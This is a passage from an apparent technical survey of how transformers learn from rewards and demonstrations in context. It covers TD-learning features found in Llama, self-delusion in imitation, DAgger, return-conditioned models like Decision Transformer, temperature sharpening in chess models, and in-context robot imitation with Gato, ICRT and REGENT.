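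The training problems were 5,000 random environments, each with nine states and four actions. The learned weights matched the construction up to scale. On 100 new environments, the transformer's updates produced nearly the same returns as the ordinary algorithms and approached the best achievable return. On a task of finding a safe path around a cliff, which looks nothing like the random environments, the trained SARSA layer matched ordinary SARSA to two decimal places. The match depended on the architecture, since a network with softmax attention and one head fell short.

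So training can find a policy-improvement rule, but Liang and Lai gave their transformer a lot of help. The rule was already in the training targets, so the transformer was imitating a learning algorithm (algorithm distillation, covered in a later section, does something similar with records of learning). The prompt contained the current values of $w$, and for actor-critic it also contained terms of the update that another program had computed. When the researchers supplied the raw features instead, the transformer no longer recovered the exact actor update. An outside program also turned the updated values into actions, collected twenty more steps of experience and built the next prompt.

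That outside program also supplied the exploration, by taking a random action 10% of the time. Neither evaluation nor improvement can replace exploration. Suppose a bandit player starts with an estimate of zero for every arm and always pulls the arm with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. A bandit has no next situation, so the TD error is just the reward minus the estimate. The first arm to pay gets a positive estimate. Later failures shrink that estimate but never bring it to zero, so the player never tries another arm. The chance that this arm is the best one is about 0.43, the same as for an arm that pays on the very first pull. From then on the player earns about 0.46 per pull on average, less than the expert's 0.55, even though it learns from every reward. A player that also pulls a random arm 10% of the time eventually finds the best arm. Once its estimates have settled,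 it pulls that arm about 92% of the time and earns 0.71 per pull on average.

### Evidence from language models

The networks in these experiments were trained on only one type of problem, in the same format as the test, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from text that isn't arranged as lists of examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that we can therefore infer little about language models from results on these networks. They also compared the gradient-descent construction with real models.

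In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built key and query matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices are much less sparse. This is a fairly weak objection because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and the same computation written in different coordinates would have few zeros. A better objection is that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions shifted when Shen and colleagues reordered the examples in its prompt. The shifts were larger than those produced by versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time.

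Shen and colleagues also compared giving LLaMA-7B a few examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. The two methods favoured different words, and prompting was usually more accurate. On a set of news articles, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. This is good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that in-context learning trains a small model inside the network, because nobody knows where to look for one. The researchers tried updating one matrix in a middle layer and one in a deep layer, and they acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possibilities.

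*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct search for TD learning in a language model. The researchers had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round, in which the first choice earned no reward but determined which rewards the second could earn. In the first seven of each run's 30 rounds, they made the choices random to expose the model to enough of the game. Llama then scored well above chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model, which applies TD updates to the values of actions, predicted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards. A model that repeated past choices did worse than chance.

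Demircan and colleagues examined Llama's internal activity using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few active features. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Since they picked the best match from many features in 80 layers, some of that correlation could be due to chance. But setting this feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least related to TD errors in the same layer did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

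In another test, Llama read the records of Q-learning agents navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted the same moves better when the records showed the true rewards than when they showed random ones, so it was using the rewards. However, a good imitator of learners would show the same pattern, so the test doesn't establish that Llama can itself learn to act from rewards.

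In the third test, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. The researchers again found features that tracked TD errors, in this case errors about which points would come up later. Removing the feature that tracked them best lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. A TD-like signal can therefore serve ordinary prediction, so finding one doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward. Demircan and colleagues studied only one family of models and did not work out which parts of the models compute the errors.

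Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a different kind of value estimate, a prediction of whether the model will answer a question correctly. Probes trained to make this prediction needed under 1% of the neurons in a layer. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, they switched off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average across four layers, but only to 74.6% when they switched off randomly chosen neurons instead. Switching off the value neurons in one of those layers hardly affected recall of facts. They also found neurons tracking TD errors, whose activity rose when a line of reasoning made unexpected progress and fell when it went wrong.

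Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may just have unusually large activity, in which case intervening on them would disrupt the model whatever they represent. The neurons also track the model's chances of answering correctly, which it could have learned to estimate during training. Linking them to learning from context would require changing only the rewards in a prompt and checking whether the estimates change too.

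## Why predicting an expert's next action differs from acting well

A model can predict an expert as well as the data allow and still act badly when it uses those predictions to choose its own actions. Ortega and colleagues attribute this failure to tasks where the expert knew something the model can't see. A larger network or more recordings would not fix it, because the model already predicts the expert correctly.

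### The prize and the frog

The simplest example has two closed boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either one, and the other contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once the expert's choice is in its context, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model has to choose instead, it draws a box from its own prediction, say box 1, and this choice becomes part of its context. In the recordings, box 1 held the prize every time somebody opened it. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, an error called self-delusion. The true probability is still 0.5, and half the time the box contains a frog.

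The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it. The model's choice had no such cause. Researchers in causal inference call an action set independently of the hidden facts an intervention, and they write it $do(a)$. With $\theta$ for the hidden task, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

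$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The first formula is correct when the actions are the expert's, and the second is correct when they are the model's own. The formulas differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would take action $a$ in task $\theta$.

### One failed pull

In the five-armed bandit, suppose the model pulls arm 3 on a new machine and gets no reward. The expert pulls arm 3 with probability 0.6 if it is the best arm and 0.1 if it isn't, so if the model treats its own pull as evidence, as though the expert had made it, the odds that arm 3 is best are multiplied by 6. A failure has probability 0.25 on the best arm and 0.75 on any other, which multiplies the odds by 1/3. Together, these updates double the odds. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the failure, and the odds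 fall to a third of what they were.

| How the model treats its pull of arm 3 | Outcome | Odds multiplied by | Probability that arm 3 is best (0.20 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | No payout | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 0.33 |
| As evidence | Payout | 6 × 3 = 18 | 0.82 |
| As an intervention | No payout | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| As an intervention | Payout | 3 | 0.43 |

Each time the deluded model pulls an arm, it becomes more confident that the arm is the expert's favourite, whether or not the pull produces a reward. Ten failures in a row on the same arm multiply the odds it assigns to that arm by 1,024. If the model settles on a wrong arm, it pulls that arm 60% of the time, as often as the expert would pull a favourite, and earns an average of 0.30 per pull, which is less than random play earns.

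Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls with each formula, on machines where arm 1 was best. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run and collected five rewards, settled mostly on arm 2 in another, and happened to find arm 1 in the third. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms early on, and across the three runs 14 of the last 15 pulls went to arm 1. Three runs are only an illustration, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic.

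The corrected model still converges to the expert's policy rather than the best one. Ortega and colleagues identify it as a form of Thompson sampling, a bandit method in which the player samples a hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. The player would normally pull the best arm under that hypothesis, but here it does what the expert would do, including the expert's mistakes, so its average reward levels off at 0.55 per pull when 0.75 is available.

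Treating actions as interventions closes the gap between the deluded model and the expert, but not the gap between 0.55 and 0.75. The model uses payouts only to infer which habit to copy, and nothing in its calculation favours a higher reward. Closing the second gap requires a different training target, such as the optimal action.

### Counterfactual teaching

An ordinary sequence model has no separate symbol for an intervention, so its context records that somebody pulled arm 3 and got nothing, but not who. The expert pulls arm 3 next 27% of the time if the expert made that first pull, but only 14% of the time if it was made by a player who didn't know the best arm. Both probabilities are correct continuations of the same context, and the training data determine which one the model learns.

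Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, that leads to the second continuation:

1. A program draws a task, for example a machine whose best arm is arm 2, and reveals it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action and draws one.
3. The expert looks at the same history and names the action it would have taken, and the program computes the model's cloning loss on that action.
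4. The program discards the expert's action and carries out the model's. The model's action and its outcome go into the context.
5. The program also trains the model to predict the outcome in the ordinary way, and the next round begins.

The model chose every action in this context without knowing the task, so those actions add no information about the task beyond what the earlier outcomes already gave. The best possible predictor of the expert's answers therefore learns to rely on the outcomes alone. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way ends up with the intervention formula, although nobody has to compute the formula or specify it for the model. After training, the model adapts to each new machine in context.

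The method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings of an expert aren't enough. Suppose the recorded expert pulled arm 2 first and the model pulls arm 4. The recording doesn't show what arm 4 would have paid. Another recording may begin with arm 4, but it may come from a machine with a different best arm, so the program can't combine the two. The problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues left it open and said a solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

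Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) found sufficient assumptions in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. The hidden task must stay fixed within each recording, which must be endless and include every action in every situation infinitely often. One can then estimate the payout rates and the expert's habits separately for each recording. On a new machine, the model gives more weight to recordings whose payout rates fit the outcomes so far, and it ignores how likely the expert would have been to make the same pulls. These assumptions are nearly realistic in the bandit, where the expert pulls every arm at least 10% of the time, but not in driving, because a recorded driver doesn't try every possible manoeuvre on an icy road.

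For harder cases, Vuorio and colleagues let the model explore the environment without knowing the task. They train one network on this experience to infer the task from outcomes, use it to label the expert's recordings, and then clone the expert given the label. This removes the need to question the expert but requires access to the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly reports that the follow-up methods it reviews need an interactive demonstrator, a simulator, or both.

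### When self-delusion matters

Ortega and colleagues concede that the problem shrinks when observations are informative. If the best arm paid with probability 0.95 and the others with 0.05, a failure would multiply an arm's odds of being the best by 1/19, outweighing the factor of 6 from the action. They accept that the effect may be negligible in many domains.

A better expert makes the problem worse. Suppose the expert in the original bandit always pulls the best arm and earns 0.75. On a new machine, a clone of this expert pulls one arm at random and then repeats it forever, because a flawless expert would have pulled only the best arm. The clone earns 0.35 on average, the same as random play.

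In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied when the delusion occurs. In their version of the bandit, each pull produces a signal that the arm was right or wrong, and the signal is sometimes false. They varied the expert's error rate and the signal's, then compared the two formulas after 2,000 pulls. The intervention formula matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The other formula worked at some combinations of error rates and failed badly at others, with a sharp boundary between them.

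The original bandit also has such a boundary. With the same expert, a model that has settled on a wrong arm can stay there forever if the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.85 and the others with probability 0.15, but at 0.87 and 0.13 it eventually leaves that arm. The outcome depends on whether the odds of the wrong arm against the best one rise or fall on average from pull to pull, and a small change in the reward probabilities can reverse the direction.

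These results come from exact formulas, but trained networks behave the same way. Vuorio and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the original bandit in runs of 100 pulls. They generated new expert data for every update, so any failure couldn't be due to a shortage of data. The ordinary clone closely matched the deluded formula and did much worse than the expert when it chose its own pulls. The network with their repair matched the intervention formula.

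Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a fix that doesn't involve an expert. Their game is a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting is the same every time for ten of them and random for the other five. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so a model trained on them learned that the lock opens once a player stops flipping switches, and it predicted the same after its own guesses. The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled. It learned that its guesses were unreliable, and their measure of delusion, which compares the model's forecast of success with the truth, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the model still had no information about the five random settings, and the share of padlocks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

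A language model's output also becomes part of its input. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that is prompted for the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the model's context, that guess looks like text from someone who knew the answer, so the model may go on to elaborate on Maxwell's authorship. Douglas's and Ortega's groups both suggest that this contributes to hallucination, but neither tested it on a language model.

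*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long tasks, where a language model's earlier errors make further errors more likely. The effect was weaker when the model saw only its most recent turns, and prompting the model to check its own work did not fully remove it. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less affected, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering ("thinking mode"). One possible explanation is that a model treats its earlier errors as evidence that a careless writer is producing the text. The disappearance in thinking mode suggests that the effect isn't an unavoidable result of a model reading its own output.

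Some current training methods for language models look a lot like counterfactual teaching, in which a teacher with information hidden from the learner labels the learner's own actions. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes one such method, on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. The student sees a problem and writes an answer. The teacher also sees a solution, and its probabilities for each next token of the student's text become the student's training targets.

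The resemblance may be superficial. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found that it mostly didn't matter whether the teacher's solution was correct. Correct and incorrect solutions changed the student in nearly the same direction, except at the tokens of the final answer. They suggest that the student benefits from the more advanced reasoning in the solution even when it leads to a wrong answer. In the bandit, by contrast, a teacher that was wrong about the best arm would be useless.

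### Compounding errors and DAgger

Imitation can also fail when the imitator sees everything the expert sees. A car that copies a human driver will sooner or later drift towards the edge of the road. The driver rarely went there, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back, and the car's next action is likely to be even worse.

Suppose a clone earns a reward of 1 per step but has a one in 10,000 chance at each step of making an unrecoverable error. It loses about 0.5 on average over 100 steps and about 48 over 1,000 steps. The loss is nearly a hundred times as large because the longer run has ten times as many chances to fail, and each failure loses about ten times as much reward. The standard analysis of behaviour cloning, which Foster and colleagues review, gives the same quadratic growth with the length of the run.

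In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to deal with this. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes it as cloning with a loop around it. The learner first trains on demonstrations and then acts. The expert looks at the situations the learner got into and says what it would have done in each. The program adds these answers to the data, retrains the learner and repeats. The car's training data then include many examples of how to steer back from the edge.

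How much DAgger helps depends on how much harm a single mistake does when the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover with a small fixed loss, the total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain cloning. Collecting expert answers also takes a lot of effort, so some versions in robotics ask for fewer of them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HG-DAgger, in which a human takes control only when the policy is performing poorly.

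Foster and colleagues argue that theorists have overstated the weakness of plain cloning. The quadratic result comes from analysing a loss that counts wrong actions, but practitioners usually minimise the log loss. This loss adds up over the steps of a trajectory, so a low value means the model gives whole trajectories nearly the right probabilities. With log loss and one policy shared across all steps, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with trajectory length if the total reward has a fixed maximum. If every step can earn a reward and the expert is deterministic, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Without further assumptions, questioning the expert can't improve on this. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's didn't grow with trajectory length.

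Their main results assume that the model can represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that next-token prediction can amplify errors when the model can't. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the model must use a single parameter for both a common context and a rare one. The rare context adds so much to the log loss that training fits the parameter to it, at the expense of accuracy in the common one. The resulting error exceeds the best available parameter's error by a factor proportional to the sequence length, even with unlimited data.

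For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces this factor to the square root of the sequence length. For a sequence of 10,000 tokens, the factor would be 100, ignoring constants. They also proved that, if a standard conjecture about computational difficulty holds, no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the class can do better in general. The amplification is a third problem, separate from self-delusion and drift, because it doesn't come from the model reading its own output.

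Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a different benefit of querying the expert, which is that the learner's network only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function. A clone has to reproduce the expert's policy, including arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Their algorithm uses no rewards, but it needs the expert's answers along its own trajectories, and they prove that recordings alone aren't enough under the same assumption. In their experiments it did better than both cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

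Robots face a harder version of the problem, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of a simple policy trained to copy an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that seem easy to control. With discrete tokens, the errors grow at most polynomially. Spreading the expert's data over more situations can prevent the exponential growth, as can committing to several actions at a time, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends.

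Compounding errors and self-delusion can both make a model go wrong early and stay wrong, but they have different causes. Errors compound because the model predicts the expert poorly in unfamiliar situations, and this stops if its predictions are exact everywhere. The bandit has no unfamiliar situations, because the expert sometimes pulls each arm and so every sequence of pulls and payouts can occur in the recordings. Even a perfect predictor of those recordings is deluded. The guarantee for cloning in Foster and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the expert's policy depends on which arm is best, which isn't in the model's input.

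DAgger helps with both failures if the learner can read its history, since the expert then labels contexts that contain the learner's own actions. Vuorio and colleagues tested it on three simulated control tasks with hidden features, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped. DAgger performed nearly as well as a clone that was given the hidden feature. Their own method, which doesn't query the expert, matched DAgger on two of the tasks and came close on the third. Swamy and colleagues gave learners the last five steps of history on two similar tasks. The history made plain clones worse, because they tended to repeat their previous action, but it didn't make DAgger learners worse.

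### Asking for a high return

Recordings sometimes include rewards, so a model can be trained by prediction and still aim higher than the average demonstrator. The best-known example is Decision Transformer, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021. During training, it takes in each situation together with the return (the total reward that followed) and predicts the action taken. At test time, the user specifies a high target return. The model predicts an action that would fit that return, a program carries out the action and subtracts the reward from the target, and the model predicts again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small network without a transformer does about as well on most of a standard set of simulated-robot tasks. Conditioning on the return therefore seems to matter more than the architecture.

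In symbols, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the recorded policy and $R$ for the target return,

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a).$$

On a bandit machine that the model already knows, copying only the expert's successful pulls improves on the expert. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time, but that arm accounts for 82% of the successful pulls because it pays three times as often as the others. A model that copies only those pulls earns 0.66 per pull, against the expert's 0.55. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that copying successes is in general a conservative way to improve a policy, provided that "success" measures what one wants. The improvement can be tiny when the arms pay at similar rates. If they paid 0.51 and 0.49, the best arm's share would rise only from 60% to 61%.

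The method breaks down when a high return is mostly luck. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 5. Only the first ever gives 10, so a model asked for 10 chooses it every time and averages 1 instead of 5. More data would only reinforce this choice, because it correctly predicts what people who got 10 had done. Asking for 5 would work, but the user would have to know beforehand that 5 is the most one can reliably get.

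Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that this weakness does not show up on most standard benchmarks because little in them is random. Their fix, ESPER, first groups trajectories by what the agent did, using a training penalty to keep information about chance outcomes out of the groups. It then replaces each trajectory's return with an estimate of its group's average return. Finally, it trains a model to predict actions from the situation and this average. In the example above, the risky action is now labelled 1 and the safe one 5, so asking for the highest label gives the safe action.

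In a gambling game whose best possible average was 1.0, ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1.0. On the same scale, return conditioning scored 0.80 and ESPER 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent who played partly at random, and they scored 0.57 and 0.81 respectively on the puzzle game 2048. A conventional method that estimates the value of each action also scored 1.0 in the gambling game but did worse than ESPER on the other two.

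Ortega and colleagues observe that conditioning a model on a target return can itself cause self-delusion. Suppose the risky action pays 10 on one machine in ten and nothing on the rest, and the model can't tell the machines apart. Given a target of 10, the model treats the target as evidence that this is the good machine. But the user chose the target without knowing anything about the machine, so it isn't evidence of which machine this is.

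A model can also make the opposite error and choose too cautiously. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, the player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first pick wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The recorded players chose at random, so only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won, because the rest picked a heart later. A model asked to win therefore starts with a heart two times in three, even though it would always pick two more diamonds after a first one. It wins two-thirds of its games when it could win them all. The model chooses its first move as if a random player would make the rest, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

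Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually removes the mismatch. In the card game, one round raises the share of wins from 67% to 75%, and a second raises it to 83%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy when the reward is a win or loss at the end and the starting policy tries every action. They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it to win against a random opponent. Its average score when moving first, with a draw counting as half a win, rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. The proof doesn't cover targets that reward luck. In the choice between a rare 10 and a certain 5, retraining on the runs that returned 10 would reinforce the worse action.

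## How far imitation alone can go

A model trained only to copy can earn more than its demonstrators, even without seeing any rewards, if their correct choices mostly agree and their mistakes differ. In the five-armed bandit, a model that can predict how often the expert pulls each arm of a machine can always choose the arm the expert pulls most often. This earns 0.75 per pull, compared with the expert's 0.55.

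### Lowering the temperature

Developers usually get this behaviour with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If $p(a)$ is the model's probability for action $a$, then at temperature $\tau$ a program draws the action from

$$p_\tau(a) \propto p(a)^{1/\tau}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the best arm's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the average reward rises to 0.70. At temperatures close to 0, the model almost always takes the most likely action.

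Zhang and colleagues prove that if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the data for any given situation, a model that imitates them needs this kind of sharpening to outperform the best one. A model that fits such data perfectly gives each action the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's. With a low enough temperature, the model outperforms the best expert whenever the most likely action under that average earns more than the best expert does.

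Suppose there are two machines and two specialists, each of whom knows a different machine. Each specialist always pulls the best arm on the machine they know, earning 0.75, and pulls at random on the other, earning 0.35, for an average of 0.55. If both supply equal shares of the recordings for each machine, the combined data put 0.6 on the best arm and 0.1 on each of the others. The original expert had the same proportions, so a plain copy earns 0.55 and a sharpened one earns 0.75 on both machines. Sharpening picks out the best arm because the informed pulls all go to it, while the random ones are spread over all five arms.

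The vote goes wrong when experts share an error. If they all pull the same wrong arm 60% of the time, a plain copy earns 0.30, while a sharpened copy earns 0.25 because it never pulls the best arm. For sharpening to work, the best arm only has to be pulled more often than any other arm. If an expert pulled it 30% of the time and each other arm 17.5%, sharpening would still raise the reward from 0.40 to 0.75.

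On a new machine, the effect of lowering the temperature depends on whether the model treats its own pulls as interventions. A deluded model does not, and it becomes more confident in an arm even when the arm fails. At zero temperature it therefore repeats its first pull forever and earns 0.35 on average. A model that does treat its pulls as interventions moves on from arms that keep failing and eventually settles on the best one. For this model, lowering the temperature can close the gap between 0.55 and 0.75 that counterfactual teaching leaves open, without a new training target, but only because the expert's favourite arm happens to be the best one.

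### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on about a billion games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three small transformers on games between players rated below 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The models predicted what came next in the text of each game, without being given the rules, the board position or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

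At a temperature near zero, the models capped at ratings of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above another can expect to score about 95% in games between them. The models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a few moves per game. In games played by the model capped at 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

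The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players were too alike, and they found that players' moves varied less as the cap rose, at least in positions common enough to measure. They argue that a player rated 1,000 resembles a stronger player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who makes random mistakes. Three models are too few to confirm this. If they are right, copying with a vote helps least when the demonstrators are already good, because they share the errors they still make.

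### Combining what different experts know

Abreu and colleagues call this removal of scattered errors skill denoising, and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalisation. To study all three, they took a large network of facts from Wikidata and gave the people and places in it invented names, so that no model could already know the facts. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, then wrote short paragraphs for a language model to learn from.

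In the denoising experiments, every expert wrote about everything and their errors were independent. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. For a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

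Real people often share misconceptions about fields they don't know, and a vote would preserve them. Skill selection avoids this problem if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove, for two experts, that a plain copy can beat both only if the expert who is better in a given situation also tends to supply more of the data on it. Suppose each bandit specialist supplies 90% of the recordings for the machine they understand. A plain copy then pulls the best arm with probability 0.92 and earns 0.71 with no change of temperature, while each specialist still averages 0.55. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

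Skill generalisation was much harder. The questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, such as where a person was born and which country that town is in. A billion-parameter model learned nearly all the individual facts and was trained on 80,000 examples that each combined facts one expert knew. It answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on the most common answer. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into skill selection, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knew.

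They also say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues similarly write that denoising is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. These experiments show that a model trained by imitation can be more reliable and contain more knowledge than any of its sources. The model came closest to something new on the two-fact questions, where it did only moderately better than guessing.

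### Gato and its unseen tasks

So far the demonstrations have all been in the training data. A user can also put demonstrations of a new task into the prompt, and DeepMind hoped to do this with its generalist agent Gato. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks, including video games, simulated robots and a real robot arm. They turned observations, text and actions into one stream of tokens and trained the model to predict the text and actions. For the simulated tasks, the demonstrations came mostly from programs that had each learned a task by reinforcement learning. Gato itself was not trained to maximise reward, although the researchers removed episodes that scored below 80% of the expert's level.

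Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. A separate version trained only on Atari video games beat the average human at 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the programs whose recorded play it learned from also scored below the human average, so one would expect a model that copied them to do the same.

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training to see how well Gato could adapt. They wanted to show it demonstrations in the prompt, but its context held only 1,024 tokens, too few for an informative example. Instead, they updated the weights of a smaller version on a limited number of demonstrations. Training on other tasks helped with swinging up a pole and with a simulated assembly job. It didn't help with the Atari game Boxing, where a network that started from random weights seemed to do better. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game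 looks too different from the rest of the data. Gato is therefore evidence that one network can copy many experts, but the experiment didn't really test whether it can learn new tasks in context.

### Training a model to use demonstrations

Later researchers designed the training so that the model would have to use its prompt. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a robot model called ICRT. A person steers the robot arm through a task, and the recorded camera images, arm positions and actions go into the model's context. The objects are then rearranged, and the model predicts the robot's actions a short sequence at a time.

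A demonstration in the prompt doesn't by itself cause self-delusion, because the demonstrator knew the task and the model is right to treat those actions as evidence. In the bandit, a model that sees one pull by the expert and repeats it earns 0.55. After twenty pulls by the expert, the arm they pulled most often is almost certainly the best, so a model that always pulls it earns nearly 0.75.

Fu and colleagues tested ICRT on new tasks, half of which involved objects absent from its training. With one demonstration, it scored 65% on picking up an object and placing it somewhere (with half marks for picking up the right object) and 93.3% on poking the right object. A similar model that received only a picture of the goal scored 33.3% on the first task and 6.7% on the second. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

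ICRT's performance depended heavily on its training data. When Fu and colleagues trained it only on a public robot dataset, it failed every trial. Many of that dataset's recordings come from scenes in which only one task is possible, so a model can learn to predict the actions without using the demonstration. Fu and colleagues' own 1,098 recordings showed scenes in which at least two tasks were possible, so the model had to use the prompt to identify the intended one. All the test tasks used movements from training, and the team says it is unclear how to extend the method to new kinds of movement.

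*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) starts from an even simpler form of copying. Its baseline searches a few demonstrations of the new task for the situation most like the current one and repeats the action taken there. The baseline needs no training, yet on unseen tasks it matched or outperformed leading generalist agents, including an open reproduction of Gato.

REGENT adds a transformer that reads the 19 most similar situations with their actions. It then mixes the two predictions,

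$$\pi(a) = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}}(a) + \big(1 - e^{-10d}\big)\,\pi_\theta(a),$$

where $d$ is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the current situation and the nearest demonstrated one. If the two are identical, REGENT copies outright. At a distance of 0.1, the copied action gets a weight of 0.37 and the transformer's prediction gets the rest.

REGENT generally beat the simple baseline on held-out robot tasks and games from the same families as its training tasks, and it improved with more demonstrations. It also beat the Gato reproduction fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. It struggled with robot bodies it hadn't seen and with very long games. When Sridhar and colleagues removed the copying term, REGENT did no better than random on unseen tasks, so the transformer alone had not learned to play new games.

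REGENT has a proven limit on how far it can fall short of the expert, and this limit shrinks as the demonstrations cover more situations. But for a run of 100 steps, the limit is informative only if every possible situation lies within about 0.001 of a demonstrated one. The limit also doesn't show whether REGENT can beat the expert.

This kind of imitation may not require training on robot data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) describes a system that converts demonstrations into numerical inputs and outputs, then feeds them to a fixed model pretrained on generic tables of numbers. This resembles the learning from labelled examples that Kirsch and colleagues studied, with robot actions in place of labels.

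### Hundreds of demonstrations for general models

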